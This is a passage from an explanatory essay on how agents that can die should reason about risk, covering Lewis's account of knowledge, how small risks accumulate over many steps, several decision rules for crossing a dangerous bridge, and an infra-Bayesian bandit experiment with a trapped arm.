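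In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) tried to keep the idea that knowledge is infallible without concluding that we know almost nothing. On his definition, a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that the people discussing the person's knowledge are properly ignoring. A drinker can therefore know that the water is safe without evidence that rules out poison, if the people discussing it are properly ignoring that possibility.

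Lewis gave rules for which possibilities people may ignore. They may never ignore the one that is true, so nobody knows that poisoned water is safe. They may ignore fewer possibilities when a mistake would be disastrous, though jurors may still ignore the idea that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot. People who are paying attention to a possibility aren't ignoring it, so if someone at the table mentions poison, it may no longer be true to say that the drinker knows the water is safe, even though the water hasn't changed.

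Lewis's account creates a problem for an agent that wants to avoid death. To check whether an action could kill it, the agent has to consider ways that might happen, and by considering them it can lose its knowledge that the action is safe. Lewis accepts that a more imaginative person may know less. He adds that knowledge is better when it depends more on eliminating possibilities and less on ignoring them. For example, a robot that has tested the floor has better knowledge that the floor will hold than a robot that never wondered about it.

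Lewis points out that jurors care less about whether they can truthfully claim to know something than about how strongly to believe it and how to vote. The same is true of an agent in front of a door. Descartes called a belief "morally certain" if it is certain enough to guide conduct, even though it might be false. How certain an agent has to be before it acts depends on what else it could do.

### Waiting has a risk too

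An agent can't stay safe by refusing every action that might kill it, because doing nothing might also kill it. A robot that stands still can run out of power or be crushed by a falling ceiling.

After the robot in the corridor read "floor" three times with its depth sensor, the risk at door 1 was about 0.07%. Suppose the ceiling above the robot has a 0.01% chance of collapsing each hour, and any room behind the door is structurally sound. Waiting seven hours is then about as risky as going through the door at once, and waiting a week carries a risk of about 1.7%.

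Waiting can still be worthwhile if the robot uses the time to learn. Suppose each reading takes an hour, and staying another hour carries a 0.01% risk. A fourth reading removes about nine-tenths of the remaining risk at the door, or 0.06%, so the robot should take it. If that reading is also "floor", the risk at the door falls below 0.008%. A fifth reading could then remove only about 0.007%, which is less than the risk of staying another hour, so the robot should go in.

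### How small risks add up

An agent that runs the same risk of death at every step is sure to die eventually, so the risk has to fall over time. How fast it falls greatly affects the agent's chance of survival.

| Risk at step t | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1% divided by t | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% divided by t² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

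Write r_t for the risk at step t. If the risks are independent and each is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the factors (1 − r_t), and

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)… > 0 if and only if r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

An agent has a chance of surviving forever only if the sum of its risks is finite. Because 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), the chance of surviving N steps is at most e^(−(r₁ + … + r_N)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there is a step after which all the remaining risks add up to less than 1/2. The chance that any of them kills the agent is at most their sum, so an agent that reaches that step has at least an even chance of surviving forever. It has some chance of reaching that step, because it faces only finitely many risks before then and none is certain to kill it.

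A risk that shrinks to zero is therefore not always enough. When the risk at step t is 0.1% divided by t, the sum of the risks grows without limit, though very slowly. The agent is certain to die eventually, but it has a better than even chance of lasting 10³⁰⁰ steps. An agent with a limited life can add up the risks it will face, because its chance of dying is never more than the total. Keeping the risk at each step below one in a million is enough to keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%.

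The same formula works for risks that aren't independent if each r_t is the chance of dying at step t given survival up to then, so it applies to the two robots with different priors. If they keep walking down the corridor forever, the robot that gave "never" no weight is sure the corridor will eventually kill it, because its estimates, 1/(n + 2), have an infinite sum. The other robot's estimates, 1/(n + 2)², have a finite sum, and after 1,000 safe walks it thinks it has a 99.9% chance of surviving every future walk.

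*The Precautionary Principle* concludes that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, even a "one-off", because the reasoning that justifies taking one such risk would also justify taking the next. This goes too far as a rule for individuals. A person who only once takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying has a 99.99% chance of surviving it, and people face some risk of dying whatever they do.

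Resets can hide the problem in experiments. *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that if someone returns a robot to the start every T steps, its risk of getting stuck stays bounded within each stretch. With a 0.1% risk per step and a reset every 100 steps, the risk per stretch is at most about 10%, however many stretches the robot completes. An agent that can die can't be reset after a fatal action, so its risk keeps accumulating for as long as it acts.

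Repetition matters much less when the danger depends on a fixed fact. Suppose there is a 0.1% probability that someone has wired a button to kill the robot, and the wiring never changes. If the robot presses the button 1,000 times, its total risk is still 0.1%, because if the first press doesn't kill it, no later press will. If the button instead kills at random on 0.1% of presses, the total risk is 63%. The robot's estimate for the first press is the same in both cases, so an agent needs to know whether repeating an action adds risk, as well as how large the risk is the first time.

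### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a robot has to cross a gorge. Taking the bridge is worth 100 if the bridge is sound, and 0 if it is rotten and the robot falls to its death. A detour is worth 90 on average, including a 0.5% chance of a fatal rockfall.

One rule is to maximise expected value. If the bridge is rotten with probability p, crossing it has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p), so the robot should cross if p is below 10%. A robot that starts with a p of 5% takes the bridge, and one that starts with 20% takes the detour, even though both have the same evidence. A dogmatic prior can make such an agent follow almost any policy.

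Even with the right probabilities, this rule can lead to certain death if there is no limit to how valuable a life can be. For example, suppose a button doubles the value of everything the robot has with probability 60% and otherwise kills it. Each press multiplies the expected value by 1.2, so the robot should always press again. After ten presses, the expected value is about six times its starting value, but the robot has only a 0.6% chance of having survived. If value has an upper limit, as AIXI's does, another press will at some point lower the expected value, so the robot should stop.

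Another rule is to cap the probability of death. With a cap of 1% per trip, both robots must avoid the bridge and may take the detour. But a robot that takes the detour every day for 200 days has a 37% chance of surviving, even though every trip is within the cap. A cap of 1% over its whole life would allow two trips, after which the robot would have to stay at home. If home carries any risk, staying there would eventually break the cap too. The rule also depends on the prior, because the robot needs a probability of death to compare with the cap.

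The robot could also guard against the worst plausible world by choosing the action whose worst result is best. If it considers a rotten bridge plausible and trusts the 0.5% figure for rockfalls, it takes the detour, without needing to know how probable a rotten bridge is. But it would make the same choice even if crossing a sound bridge were worth a million. And if it also thinks it plausible that rocks are certain to fall on the detour and that its home is about to collapse, every action is worth 0 in the worst case, so the rule gives it no basis for choosing.

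To avoid this, someone has to decide which worlds are plausible. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent leaves out the least probable ones, so its choices again depend on a prior.

### An experiment with a trap

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, combines averages with worst cases. An agent averages over possibilities where it has grounds for assigning probabilities. Where it has none, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, it assumes the worst. Roughly, it picks the policy with the highest value of

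min (λ E_μ[f] + b),

where the minimum runs over the hypotheses in its set. For each one, E_μ[f] is the average reward under ordinary probabilities μ, λ is a weight, and b keeps account of value in branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. By keeping b, the agent makes later choices that agree with the plan it would have made at the start.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Given only ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

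In another test, an infra-Bayesian agent chose between two arms, like those of a slot machine, each paying 0 or 1. At each step, an unknown process set new odds of paying 1, between 30% and 70% for arm 1 and between 40% and 80% for arm 2. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if arm 1 had paid better every time so far, because arm 1's odds could drop to 30% as soon as it switched. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior first, but if it treated all the allowed odds as equally likely, it would also pull arm 2.

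Another experiment added a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 70% arm also had a small chance of a catastrophe that lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which and assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability. Some always chose the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy"), and others used Thompson sampling.

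| Agent | Actual share of risky worlds | Agent's prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | none | 0% | 39.6 |
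| Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The greedy Bayesian agent was as safe as the infra-Bayesian one when its prior was right, but it had a catastrophe in about two-thirds of runs when its prior was wrong. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. In that case, an agent that always pulled that arm would have a catastrophe in 63% of runs, so the agents with the wrong prior did about as badly as if they had never suspected a trap.

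If those figures are right, the prior has to be very wrong to do this much harm. An agent that knows which arm pays better, and gives risky worlds a probability α, expects 0.7 − 10α from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trapped arm whenever α is above 4%. The experiment shows what happens to a Bayesian agent that is almost sure it is safe, but provides little evidence about one with moderate doubts.

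The infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its score in safe worlds. It pulled the worse arm nearly every time and earned about 30 points instead of 70, for a median regret of 39.6 out of a maximum of 40. It couldn't discover its mistake, because the worse arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds.

Aryal and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which no action changes what the agent will face next, so it can't yet deal with mistakes that lead to a trap several steps later. Its regret also grows in proportion to time. The catastrophe in the experiment is a large loss rather than death, so a Bayesian agent that hit the trap could learn from it and switch arms.

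The agent's success also depended on its designers telling it where a trap could be. If the trap had been on the arm with the lower reward, the agent's caution would have led it to pull that arm. Suppose the designers had allowed for a trap on either arm, with the same 1% chance of catastrophe, and the agent had learned which arm gave the higher reward. For a single pull, the policy with the best worst case would then be to choose an arm by tossing a fair coin. In a risky world, the agent would pull the trapped arm half the time.
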